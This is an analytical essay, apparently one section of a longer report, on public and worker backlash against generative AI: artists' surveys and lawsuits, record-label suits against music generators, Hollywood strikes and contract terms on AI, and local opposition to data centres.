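Consent matters to people who might otherwise use the tools. One illustrator surveyed for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) had experimented with Midjourney but stopped on learning that it used artists' work without permission. In three experiments reported in *AI Contextual Information Shapes Moral and Aesthetic Judgements of AI-Generated Visual Art*, factual information about how AI systems work made people judge AI art less morally acceptable, for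 example when somebody profited from it, while hearing about the art's success made no clear difference. If the first result holds outside the laboratory, people may have been calm about Google Translate partly because they didn't know how it had learned. Artists also object to training that is legal. Japan has allowed companies to train on copyrighted material without permission since a 2018 change in the law, and protests broke out there anyway.

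Artists' complaints about lost commissions closely match those of translators. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 80% felt they competed with generative AI, 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn, and 54% reported lower income. Some respondents were working from AI pictures sent by clients, much as translators now correct machine output.

The complaint most particular to AI-generated images is that they imitate named artists. Many people can recognise an illustrator's style at a glance, while few could identify a translator from a page of prose. Only cloned voices are nearly as recognisable. The law offers artists little help because copyright protects particular works but not styles. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), the defendants rely on this distinction, arguing that their pictures copy only a photographic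 "look" from about 104,000 car photographs. Some artists therefore protect their work with software such as Glaze, a free University of Chicago program that slightly alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style.

People have long argued about whether pictures made with new machines are art. In *Visual Artists, Technological Shock, and Generative AI*, Jones, Gupta and Ritchie (2024) note that the poet Charles Baudelaire called photography "art's mortal enemy". People eventually accepted photography as art, so the complaint that AI-generated images are not art may fade too. Jones and colleagues are less hopeful because they think image generators blend existing pictures into bland pastiche and so discourage the invention that earlier technologies eventually prompted.

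AI-made work floods every medium in which AI makes production nearly free. By November 2025 the music service Deezer was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, roughly a third of its new uploads. Illustrators are also harmed because viewers now suspect all of them of using AI. One artist told Jiang and colleagues that she records herself working in case someone accuses her. Another said that art directors would blacklist an illustrator caught with AI art.

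### How far artists agree

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They found that 99% disliked generative AI, including 92% who disliked it strongly, and 85% never used it in their work. The researchers recruited 343 of the artists through online communities and checked portfolios or similar evidence to keep out impostors. They recruited the other 35 at a professional convention or through artists the first author trusted.

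The researchers checked that participants were artists, but the sample may not be typical of artists. The invitation described a study of AI's effects on their workplace, which probably attracted people with grievances, as the researchers acknowledge. It spread from the social network of the first author, who is also an illustrator, and 218 of the participants lived in the United States. About two thirds identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. Oliver Haimson and colleagues found that transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans view AI more negatively than other Americans do. The 99% figure is therefore good evidence that a large and very hostile group exists, but it doesn't reliably show what share of the profession that group makes up.

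The artists in Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein's analysis, which reused answers that Juniper Lovato and colleagues had collected from 252 practising American artists for a 2024 paper, were much more divided. Only 60 saw AI purely as a threat and 44 purely as a good thing. Of the other 148, 55 saw it as both. Artists who had used AI art models were nearly three times as likely to see it as both as those who hadn't (29.7% against 10.9%). One group of 18 artists saw AI as a threat to their work and said that artists should own what AI makes from it, but would have donated their own pictures for training.

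These results conflict less than they appear to. Lovato's sample included 108 painters and 49 photographers but only six illustrators, and a painter who sells canvases is less threatened by a free image generator than someone who draws book covers on commission. Its responses are also about two years older. The survey questions differed too, and a person can see AI as a positive development in some respects and still dislike it.

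### Seventeen painters over five years

In *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed the same Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025, which can show whether artists change their minds in a way a single survey can't. The study started with 17 painters, 11 of them professionals, and 13 remained at the end. The researchers recruited them before the big public generators appeared, so the sample can't have favoured people who were already angry about them. The painters rated their agreement with each statement from 0 to 10.

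| Average agreement | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall, I tend to have a positive attitude" to AI in creative work | 2.18 | 1.20 | 5.07 | 8.07 | 7.57 |
| Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarification | 7.82 | 8.40 | 9.07 | 9.57 | 9.57 |

In 2022 the painters called AI images garbage. Two years later many were using the tools for backgrounds, colour schemes and rough sketches. Professionals, who had the most income at stake, ended up viewing the tools more favourably than hobbyists did. This is evidence against a simple version of identity threat, in which people with the strongest professional identity resist longest.

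Their acceptance was partly reluctant. "Even if I don't like AI art, I have no choice," one said in 2024, because colleagues were already using it. *Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same group, reports that five of the 14 painters interviewed in 2025 had seen lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. One had gone from one concept drawing a week to three or four a day for about the same money. Others kept AI out of the part of the work that felt like their own. One let it do backgrounds but never a character's face.

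The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effects of better software or pressure at work. The copyright question is also ambiguous, since someone who wants to own the pictures they make with AI could agree with it as strongly as someone who objects to AI training on artists' work. Still, opposition that softens when a tool becomes useful looks more like worry about work and status than an objection that holds regardless of consequences. The American artists in Jiang's survey were still almost unanimously hostile three years after Stable Diffusion, so the Chinese pattern may not hold elsewhere.

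### What the label does

Millions of people who don't sell art also dislike AI art, and one explanation is that it threatens their identity as humans. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler et al., 2023) tested this explanation in four experiments, in which 1,708 participants saw the same artworks with different labels. People liked a work less when the label attributed it to AI, because they found it less creative and felt less awe. The effect was stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative.

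Using identical works rules out the explanation that AI pictures are worse, but an AI label may also suggest that nobody made much effort or that somebody's work was stolen. The link to beliefs about human creativity supports the identity-threat explanation, although the experimenters couldn't randomly assign those beliefs. In the same set of experiments on moral judgement, a separate test of unconscious associations found that participants did not reliably link human art with good qualities and AI art with bad ones. Giving a picture a lower rating is also a much weaker response than signing a petition.

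*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) reports on an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten had run two years earlier. The 11,123 participants had to pick out the human-made pictures from a set of 50 unlabelled ones, 26 of which were AI-made. The median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants also named a favourite picture and rated AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 to 5.

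Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite. Choosing at random would have produced about 52%, so their dislike barely affected what they picked. Among those keenest on AI art, 60% chose one. Of the critics who chose an AI picture, 80% thought a human had made it, compared with 56% among the enthusiasts. Only about one in ten of the critics knowingly chose an AI picture.

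These people object mostly to where the pictures come from, not to how they look. The same was true of readers who believed that whichever translation they preferred must be the human one. The test is a limited guide to public opinion because its participants were self-selected readers of one technology-minded blog, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious faults. It also can't distinguish identity threat from moral objection, because its questions covered artistic merit but not consent.

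If people care more about how an image was made than how it looks, backlash should come when they learn that AI made it. The disputes over advertisements and games fit this well. Players were content with the *Magic* picture until someone looked at it closely. Comments on TikTok, where AI-made content is supposed to carry a label, suggest something similar. Wang and colleagues compared 207 posts of AI paintings with 210 of human ones and found more negative comments on the AI paintings. Perceived theft was one of the reasons. The quality of the pictures, which another program scored, did not significantly change how much people engaged with them.

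### Whether the threat is to one's own craft

If AI threatens people mainly by matching their particular skill, illustrators should object more to image generators than to chatbots. In *ORIBA*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 14 artists who draw their own original characters to rate both on a five-point scale. Chat systems averaged 4.07 and image generators 3.07. Nobody rated chat systems below the midpoint, while opinions on image generators ranged from 1 to 5. The artists were about equally familiar with both.

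Companies trained both image generators and chatbots on other people's work without asking, so a general objection to such training would have lowered both scores. The gap suggests that people react most strongly when the skill or the data is their own. These two explanations can't be separated here, because an image generator threatens an illustrator's skill, uses their pictures and competes for their income. The sample is also tiny, and the artists had volunteered to try a chatbot, so people who disliked chatbots presumably stayed away. Asking writers the same two questions would help, since they should prefer the image generator if people object most to systems that threaten their own craft.

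Other studies make the pattern look weaker. Among the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 88% never used image generators and 85% never used generative AI at all, so very few avoided image generators but used AI for text. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 15 queer American artists, nine of whom disliked generative AI. One of the most hostile works in crochet, origami and Lego, crafts that an image generator cannot perform. Another participant draws comics and likes generative AI. Several participants objected to the exploitation of workers in general. Solidarity and moral judgement can evidently lead people to oppose generative AI even when it doesn't threaten their own skills.

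### Whether the critics are a minority

*Dream machine* used general polls to argue that hostility to generative AI comes from a vocal minority. The test behind *Beauty Is Human* supports this view more specifically, since 42% of respondents were positive about AI art and 33% were negative. The number of Ghibli-style pictures also supports it, as do the more than 10 billion views that TikTok posts tagged "aiart" had received by December 2023. Even among the artists in Lovato's sample, fewer than a quarter saw AI purely as a threat.

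The argument is probably right about the public but less convincing about working illustrators. Views are weak evidence of approval because TikTok chooses what people see, and the readers of a blog popular in the technology industry don't represent other people well. Critics have also won disputes over particular pictures despite being few, since a company that wants a cheap advertisement has little reason to keep it once coverage focuses on the use of AI.

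The loudest critics of AI art may misrepresent artists. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein compared artists' survey answers with 1,736 passages from news, podcasts, legal filings and research. Software sorted the passages into 20 topics, and nearly all the artists' answers fell into two. Many different views about ownership ended up in a topic about whether AI art is authentic. People who follow the public debate could easily conclude that artists want AI art to disappear, but many artists want a share of the money, a label or a right to refuse.

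### AI-generated music

Musicians make most of the same complaints, but large companies own much of the music. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, and streaming services removed it within days after Universal Music complained. In June 2024 the three major record companies sued Suno and Udio, which generate whole songs from a written request. By the end of 2025 Universal and Warner had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with Suno. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they generated as part of its move to licensed music.

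Universal's case against Suno continued, with an August 2026 deadline for motions that could decide it before trial (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case*, 2025). The record companies won a binding limit on Udio in 16 months, while Andersen and her co-plaintiffs have waited almost four years for a decision on fair use. Wilson and Olson would both have expected three large companies to do better than thousands of freelancers. It is still unclear how much of the settlement money will reach musicians.

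### Backlash levels and the five predictors

Opposition was strongest where people could name the artist. It succeeded most often against a single product that its owner could easily drop, while image generators remain on sale. Salience is the hardest predictor to judge here because the press paid little attention to AI art in the months before the protests, and much of the later coverage was about the protests.

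| Use | Backlash level | Salience | Identity threat | Visibility | Organised losers | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI art as a curiosity, 2018 to mid-2022 | 0 to 1 | Low | Low to moderate | High for the pictures, but no obvious loser | Low | Low |
| Training on artists' pictures, 2022–2026 | 3, with the main rulings pending | High in late 2022, moderate since | High | High once artists could search the data | Moderate: few union members, but shared sites, class actions and later film studios | High, over consent |
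| Imitating a named artist or studio, 2022–2026 | 2, and 4 for Mimic | High, but briefly | High | High | Low | High |
| Advertisements and games, 2023–2026 | 2, and 4 for single items | Moderate, in bursts | Moderate | High after disclosure or detection | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI-generated music, 2023–2026 | 3, and 4 for Udio | Moderate | High among musicians | Low for listeners, high for record companies | High | High, over consent and cloned voices |

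## AI in film and television

Generative AI threatens screenwriters and actors in much the same way as it threatens illustrators, who are still waiting for courts to rule on whether AI companies may train on their work. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the writers and actors had won binding limits on AI from every major Hollywood studio. They had strong unions, and their contracts happened to expire in 2023.

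### How a strike stops every studio at once

American unions often bargain with one employer at a time, but Hollywood's studios and streaming services negotiate together through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), whose members include Netflix, Disney, Amazon and Sony. Each union signs a single contract with the alliance, until recently for three years at a time, and promises not to strike while it is in force. When the contract expires, the union's members can stop work for every studio on the same day, so no studio can take business from a rival whose workers are on strike.

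Unions can discipline members who keep working during a strike. They can also offer the private inducements that Olson thought large groups need. Writers, for example, qualify for a union health plan by earning about $47,000 a year on union contracts.

Freelance illustrators can't strike over AI as easily as screenwriters can. American law lets employees bargain collectively, but independent contractors who jointly refuse work to raise their fees risk an antitrust suit. Screenwriters count as employees, even those who work alone at home on one script at a time. Because they are employees, the studio owns the copyright in their scripts, so they usually can't sue over AI training, whereas freelance illustrators can.

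### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike on 2 May 2023, mostly over pay and the size of writing teams. It also wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating AI text as source material, and training AI on members' scripts. WGA's *The Campaign* records that the AMPTP, which negotiates for the studios, rejected these demands and offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

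The demand about source material concerned credit and money, because a writer who adapts existing work, such as a novel, can earn less and receive a smaller credit than one who writes an original script. A studio could have generated a poor draft in minutes and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate, as translation agencies do with post-editing.

The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike lasted 148 days. Under the contract that ended it, AI output doesn't count as a script or as source material, so a writer who reworks it gets the fee and credit for a new script. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and can't require them to use AI. Writers may use it themselves if the studio agrees. The union gave up its demand for a ban, so studios may still generate scripts, but doing so saves them much less money.

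### The actors' strike

SAG-AFTRA, which represents about 160,000 actors and other performers, joined the writers on strike on 14 July. The two unions had not been on strike together since 1960. SAG-AFTRA's main concern about AI was digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or appearance.

SAG-AFTRA and the AMPTP gave incompatible accounts of what the studios had offered. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and use the scans forever without consent. Four days later, SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) put the payment at half a day's labour. The AMPTP told Next TV that the claim was false and that its proposal let a studio use the replica only in the film the actor was hired for, unless the actor agreed to more. Whichever account was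 right, it is easy to picture the harm to an extra who is scanned once and never hired again.

The actors' strike lasted 118 days, their longest ever according to Schuhrke (2024) in *Lights, Camera, Collective Action*. On day 116, the two sides were still arguing over scans of dead performers. The studios' "last, best and final offer" would have let them use these scans without permission from the estate or the union, according to TVLine's *Proposed No-Consent Use Of Dead, Scanned Actors Holds Up SAG-AFTRA Talks*. The studios dropped this proposal two days later.

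Under the 2023 contract, a studio must describe how it will use an actor's replica, get the actor's clear consent, and ask again before using the replica in another project. If the studio makes the replica as part of a job, it pays the actor for the days the work would have taken in person. For replicas made outside a job, the contract requires consent but leaves payment to negotiation. DLA Piper (2023) reports that 78.33% of voting members approved the deal.

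Consent protects actors less when they badly need the job. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, SAG-AFTRA addressed whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica: "The short answer is yes." According to the bulletin, producers had already been making scans a condition of work, and the contract at least gives actors notice. An extra who refuses can't count on keeping the part, though a star probably would.

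### Training on past work

Neither contract banned AI training. The WGA reserved the right to argue that its contract or the law already forbids such training, but the union did not explain to Vice what that meant in practice. In September 2024, the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a private model on its film and television library. That December, the WGA urged the studios to sue AI companies that had trained on its members' work, because the studios owned the copyright.

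The 2026 contracts include only limited provisions on AI training. According to the WGA's summary, a company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative system must notify the union in writing, and the union can ask to discuss the licence and any payment to writers. The actors' version has the same limits. It covers paid licences to outside companies for systems that are "public-facing" and commercially available, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Under that wording, a private model like the one Runway built for Lionsgate would apparently not be covered, nor would a model that a studio trained for itself.

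Neither union can veto a licence or claim a fixed share of the money. The writers now have a right to a meeting about AI training, which is close to what the studios offered on AI in general before the 2023 strike.

### Tilly Norwood and the 2026 contracts

Tilly Norwood is a computer-generated "actress" from Xicoia, the AI division of the production company Particle6. It first appeared in a comedy sketch in July 2025, according to Fox Business' *SAG-AFTRA condemns AI 'synthetic performers' after artificial actress goes viral*. It drew an uproar in late September, after the company's founder, Eline Van der Velden, told a Zurich audience that a talent agency might sign the character within months.

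Actors including Emily Blunt and Melissa Barrera objected. SAG-AFTRA said it was "opposed to the replacement of human performers by synthetics" (Fortune, 2025) and accused the makers of using "stolen performances". Van der Velden replied in a post that AI could be one more form of artistic expression, and turned off comments on it.

No actor is known to have lost a part to the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood, so the case resembles the hypothetical museum portrait. But the public ignored the character for two months, until its maker presented it as a rival for jobs. Actors had good reason to object to the prospect of losing work, and their union could turn their objections into a bargaining demand.

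SAG-AFTRA was expected to ask for a rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", that would make producers who used a synthetic performer pay the union what a human would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that this was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The 2023 contract already required notice and bargaining. In 2026 the studios also agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a human and a digital replica of one. If they break the agreement, the union can seek damages in arbitration that exceed an actor's normal fee.

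The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty will deter producers, who would also have to allow about a month for the process. He may be right, but it was an easy promise for studios that had no immediate plans to use synthetics. The contract also doesn't bind companies that haven't signed it. In July 2026 Particle6 announced a feature film for the character, which is still in development, and the company now describes the whole effort as an "awareness project".

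The other new terms for actors are more concrete:

- A replica made from existing footage, without a scan, now has the same protection as one made from a scan.
- Replicas made outside the job now earn at least the daily minimum rate, plus residuals, the payments actors receive when a programme is shown again.
- From July 2027 studios need consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language, which the 2023 contract had let them do without asking.
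- Studios can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The last of these keeps strikes effective, because a walkout would cost studios much less if they could finish a film with digital replicas of the striking actors.

None of these agreements took a strike. The writers agreed terms after three weeks of talks. The actors ratified theirs in June with 91.42% in favour, though only 19.25% of members voted, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The directors' union announced a deal the same month that, according to the DGA (2026), gives directors control over AI-generated footage and renews a 2023 promise that a person will continue to do their work. The directors had won that promise without striking, a month into the writers' walkout, so the threat of a strike may sometimes be enough.

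### The video game strike

SAG-AFTRA's video game voice and motion-capture performers began a strike on 26 July 2024, and the union suspended it on 11 June 2025. AI was the main issue, including whether protections would cover performers when a game uses their movements but not their faces or voices. The new contract requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike.

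This strike succeeded, but it lasted more than twice as long as either Hollywood strike, probably because it stopped less work. Games take years to make, and programmers and artists could keep working without the performers. Many games already in production were exempt, and other companies signed interim agreements with the union and kept working.

### Sympathy or the power to stop production

The American public clearly favoured the striking writers and actors. Gallup's *More in U.S. See Unions Strengthening and Want It That Way* (2023) reports that in August 2023 Americans sided with the writers over the studios by 72% to 19% and with the actors by 67% to 24%. AP-NORC's *Half of the public approve writers and actors striking against Hollywood studios* (2023) reports a September poll that also let people sympathise with both sides or neither, and 55% still sided with the strikers, compared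 with 3% for the studios.

Many people agreed with the writers about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 48% thought it would be good to stop studios from replacing writers with AI. When asked about studios using AI to help write films and programmes, 52% thought it would be bad and 10% thought it would be good.

But only a minority of sympathisers were ready to take action that would cost a studio money. According to AP's report on the poll, 27% would consider cancelling a streaming service, while 44% would not, and a third would consider boycotting television shows. The unions had not asked for either action, so these answers show at most willingness, which people usually overstate.

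The strikes cost the studios far more. On the eve of the actors' walkout, the AMPTP said that "studios cannot operate without the performers". Warner Bros. Discovery told investors in August that the writers' strike had saved it about $100 million in the second quarter because it was spending less on production. In early September, however, it warned that the two strikes would cut its 2023 earnings by $300 million to $500 million. The writers reached a deal later that month. The timing of the talks also suggests that the strikes put pressure on the studios, since formal negotiations with the writers resumed only in August, after the actors had also stopped work.

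The effects of sympathy and lost production can't be fully separated, because both polls took place after the strikes had halted filming. Among people who had heard at least something about the strikes, 63% approved of them, compared with 29% of other respondents. They may have been persuaded by the news, or supporters may have followed it more closely. Sympathy probably helped the strikers hold out, but lost production explains the result better, because the studios faced little risk of losing customers and a growing risk of having nothing new to show them.

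### Crafts with less to bargain with

Other film workers mostly did less well than writers and actors, which suggests that sympathy did not decide the outcome. In March 2024, actors who voice television cartoons voted 95.52% in favour of a contract with what SAG-AFTRA calls strong AI protections. The Animation Guild, which represents the people who draw the cartoons, reached its own agreement late that year. It gives them notice when a studio wants them to use generative AI and a right to be consulted, but no right to refuse. About a quarter of those who voted rejected it. Studios already send much of their animation abroad, so an American strike would stop less of it.

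Visual effects artists had even less leverage. Most worked for specialist companies in several countries that compete for studio contracts, and few had a union contract when the strikes began. Marvel's own effects crew did not vote to unionise until September 2023, when the vote was unanimous.

In July 2025 Netflix said that it had used generative AI to create a scene of a building collapsing in the Argentine series *El Eternauta*, about ten times faster than with ordinary effects tools. Netflix called the scene its first finished footage made with generative AI. It also said that the series could not have afforded the scene otherwise, so it is unclear whether any artist lost work. The scene fits a wider pattern in which studios use AI most openly where contracts restrict them least. For instance, Disney's licensing deal with OpenAI excluded actors' faces and voices.

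### Backlash levels and the five predictors

Identity threat and moral objection were about as strong among illustrators as among writers and actors, so neither explains why the writers and actors won limits on AI sooner. The organised losers theory explains this better. The writers' success also suggests that workers who can strike don't need the public to recognise them in advance, since few viewers could name the writer of their favourite programme. Actors are a weaker test of this because many are famous.

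| Use | Backlash level | Salience | Identity threat | Visibility | Organised losers | Moral objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts, 2023–2026 | 3, then 4 from September 2023 | Moderate before the strike, high during it | High | Low until the strike, then high | High | Moderate |
| Digital replicas of screen actors, 2023–2026 | 3, then 4 from November 2023 | High in 2023, low by 2026 | High | High | High | High, over consent |
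| Training on scripts and performances, 2023–2026 | 3, with only notice and discussion required from 2026 | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low | High for strikes, low for lawsuits | High, over consent |
| Replicas of video game performers, 2024–2025 | 3, then 4 in 2025 | Low | High | Low | Moderate to high | High, over consent |
| Synthetic performers such as Tilly Norwood, 2025–2026 | 2, then 4 for the major studios in 2026 | High, but briefly | High | High, though no known job loss | High | High |
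| AI in animation and visual effects, 2023–2026 | 1 to 3, with weak limits in animation | Low | High within the trades | Low | Moderate in animation, low in visual effects | Moderate |

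## AI data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones train AI models or run them for users. By November 2026, several American towns had banned data centres, New York had paused permits for the largest ones, and people had marched against them in Dublin and Helsinki. The identity-threat theory predicts little opposition to data centres, because they do not match any human skill.

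### What a data centre needs from a place

According to Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, a developer proposed an 800-megawatt data centre campus in Janesville, Wisconsin, with 11 buildings on the site of an old General Motors factory, at a cost of about $8 billion. Running at full power all year, the campus would use about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity, as much as some 650,000 average American homes. Janesville has about 66,000 people. To serve a customer that large, a power company may have to build lines, substations and power plants.

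Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. Sealed cooling systems use far less water but usually more electricity, so a developer who responds to complaints about water can worsen complaints about electricity. Fans run day and night, and diesel generators provide backup during power cuts. A centre planned for Piaseczno, near Warsaw, would have 49 generators and tanks for 1.3 million litres of diesel, 35 metres from the nearest house, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Bunt przeciw centrom danych wpłynął na wybory w USA* (2026).

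In return, a town gets construction work, property tax and some permanent jobs, though few for the size of the building. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical data centre there employs about 50 people full time. Many American states also exempt the computers from sales tax, and towns may offer further tax relief. Wilson would expect opposition, because the neighbours bear the noise and the building work while AI users worldwide share the benefits.

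### Where residents can say no

American local governments divide land into zones and decide what people may build in each. A developer who wants to put a data centre on farmland usually has to ask the council or county board to rezone the land or grant a special permit. The council or board must announce the request, hold a public hearing and vote. In many places, opponents who lose the vote can sue over procedural mistakes or collect signatures for a referendum. Where zoning rules already allow data centres, residents may have no hearing to attend, so opponents have begun to campaign against those rules too.

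Opponents can also raise objections when states regulate electricity. State commissions approve most power companies' rates and many of the lines they build, and consumer groups can take part in those cases. The hearings are technical and few residents attend, so they are closer to Culpepper's quiet politics than council meetings are.

Residents can also vote out officials who supported a project. In Festus, Missouri, all four council members who had supported a $6 billion data centre on 360 acres and stood for re-election in April 2026 lost to candidates who opposed it and promised more transparency, according to NPR Illinois (2026).

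On the same day, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted on a rule about public financing. American cities often pay for a development's roads and pipes, then recover the money from the extra property tax it brings in. Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026) reports that 66.4% of voters backed requiring a public vote on any new scheme of this kind above $10 million. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, describes the referendum as the country's first of its kind. It restricted only future projects, so it did not affect the campus that had prompted it.

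Residents can object to a data centre before it is built, at a meeting whose date they know in advance, to a politician whose name they know. Illustrators could object to the use of their pictures only after a model had been trained, online or in court, because a company needs no permit to train one.

### How unpopular data centres are

Gallup (2026) asked 1,000 American adults in March about building a data centre in their area to support AI. 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favour. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant, and opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001. The margin of error was 4 points, so chance can't explain the gap between 71% and 53%.

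Dread doesn't explain why data centres are less popular than nuclear plants. Nuclear power was the classic example of a dreaded technology in Slovic's research, and a data centre can't melt down. But a nuclear plant at least supplies electricity to the people around it, and usually employs hundreds of them.

Majorities of every party opposed data centres, though Democrats were more often strongly opposed (56%) than Republicans (39%). Gallup asked about reasons in a separate web survey in April, reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About a fifth mentioned the quality of local life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Pollution, including noise, came up in 16% of answers. Worries about AI itself made up most of the rest. Among supporters,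 55% mentioned jobs.

Worry about the environment predicts opposition to a local data centre better than worry about energy does, although politicians talk mostly about bills. Among people worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who weren't worried. The gap between people who were and weren't worried about the cost and supply of energy was only 8 points.

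### Counting blocked projects

Journalists most often quote figures from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centres in the United States. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 Update* states that opponents helped block or delay projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, usually reported as 48 projects. Its *Q1 2026* adds at least 75 more projects, worth about $130 billion, for the first three months of 2026. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same quarter, according to Fortune (2026).

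Data Center Watch's totals are less reliable than they look because they include the full publicly disclosed value of each project, even if it only starts six months late. In the first report, which covered two years, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). A few giant projects also dominate the totals. The second quarter of 2025 alone accounts for $98 billion from 20 projects, well over half of that year's total.

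It is even harder to tell why a project was dropped. Developers also drop projects because they can't get power, money or a tenant, and some file similar plans in several places and build only one. In its public summaries, Data Center Watch doesn't explain how it separates these cases from projects that residents stopped. Its 2025 summary also gives two different totals, $152 billion and $156 billion.

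Data Center Watch also has a commercial interest in its findings. The AI security company 10a Labs funds it, and it put its *Q2 2025 Update* on sale for $2,500. Developers and investors are the natural buyers, and they'll be more interested if the risk looks large. Campaigners like large totals too, so neither side has much reason to correct them.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre project called Project Blue, although the developer then looked for another way to build it. That October, Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected. Both decisions score a 4, but only for one site each. A developer can try another county, so a refusal limits where companies build more than how much they build.

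### New York's pause and other state laws

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would halt certain new permits for large data centres for one year. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill covers centres that draw more than 20 megawatts. It would also create separate electricity and water rates for them, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

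On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that puts a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. She said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", depleted water or noise (King (2026), *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). In early September, she had still not decided on the legislature's stricter bill (Hughes (2026), *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

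The order is narrower than the headlines suggested. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, stresses that it isn't a blanket ban. The order doesn't cover smaller centres or, presumably, projects that need no state environmental permit. State officials must hold a technical conference by the end of December and publish proposals on connecting large electricity users by 12 February 2027.

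New York also had almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*), so it had few owners, employees or tax-dependent towns to defend them. The pause was still more than symbolic, because by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to the law firm Linklaters.

Other states have considered similar limits. Data Center Watch counted 14 states with proposals for statewide moratoria in early 2026. The proposals came from both parties, and Maine's fell one House vote short. New Jersey's governor instead signed three laws in July, one of which creates a separate process for setting data centres' electricity prices, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a campaigners' press release that urged New York to do the same.

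### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November voters in American towns and counties decided 41 local measures about data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Ballotpedia). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centres.

| What voters did | Number of measures |
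|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved new zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning, a new permitted use or development terms | 6 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood) | 1 |

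These results are evidence that opponents can win once they get a vote, but they don't show that 40 out of 41 American towns would vote the same way. Measures mostly reach the ballot where a dispute already exists, and towns that had welcomed a data centre without a fight had no reason to hold a vote. By the list above, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine had no legal force.

Some of the measures left room for a deal. Perry, Ohio, required large developers seeking certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, also in Ohio, required a public vote on developments that use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. But most of the limits that passed were bans or moratoria, so many voters evidently didn't want to negotiate.

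### Protests in Ireland, Finland and Poland

About 2,000 people marched in Dublin on 7 November in what The Irish Times calls the first national protest against data centres (*‘They are tearing communities apart’*, 2026). The newspaper also reports almost 100 protests in 16 European countries around that weekend (*‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’*, 2026). The coalition behind them, Stop Dirty Data Centres, wants an immediate moratorium on large data centres across Europe.

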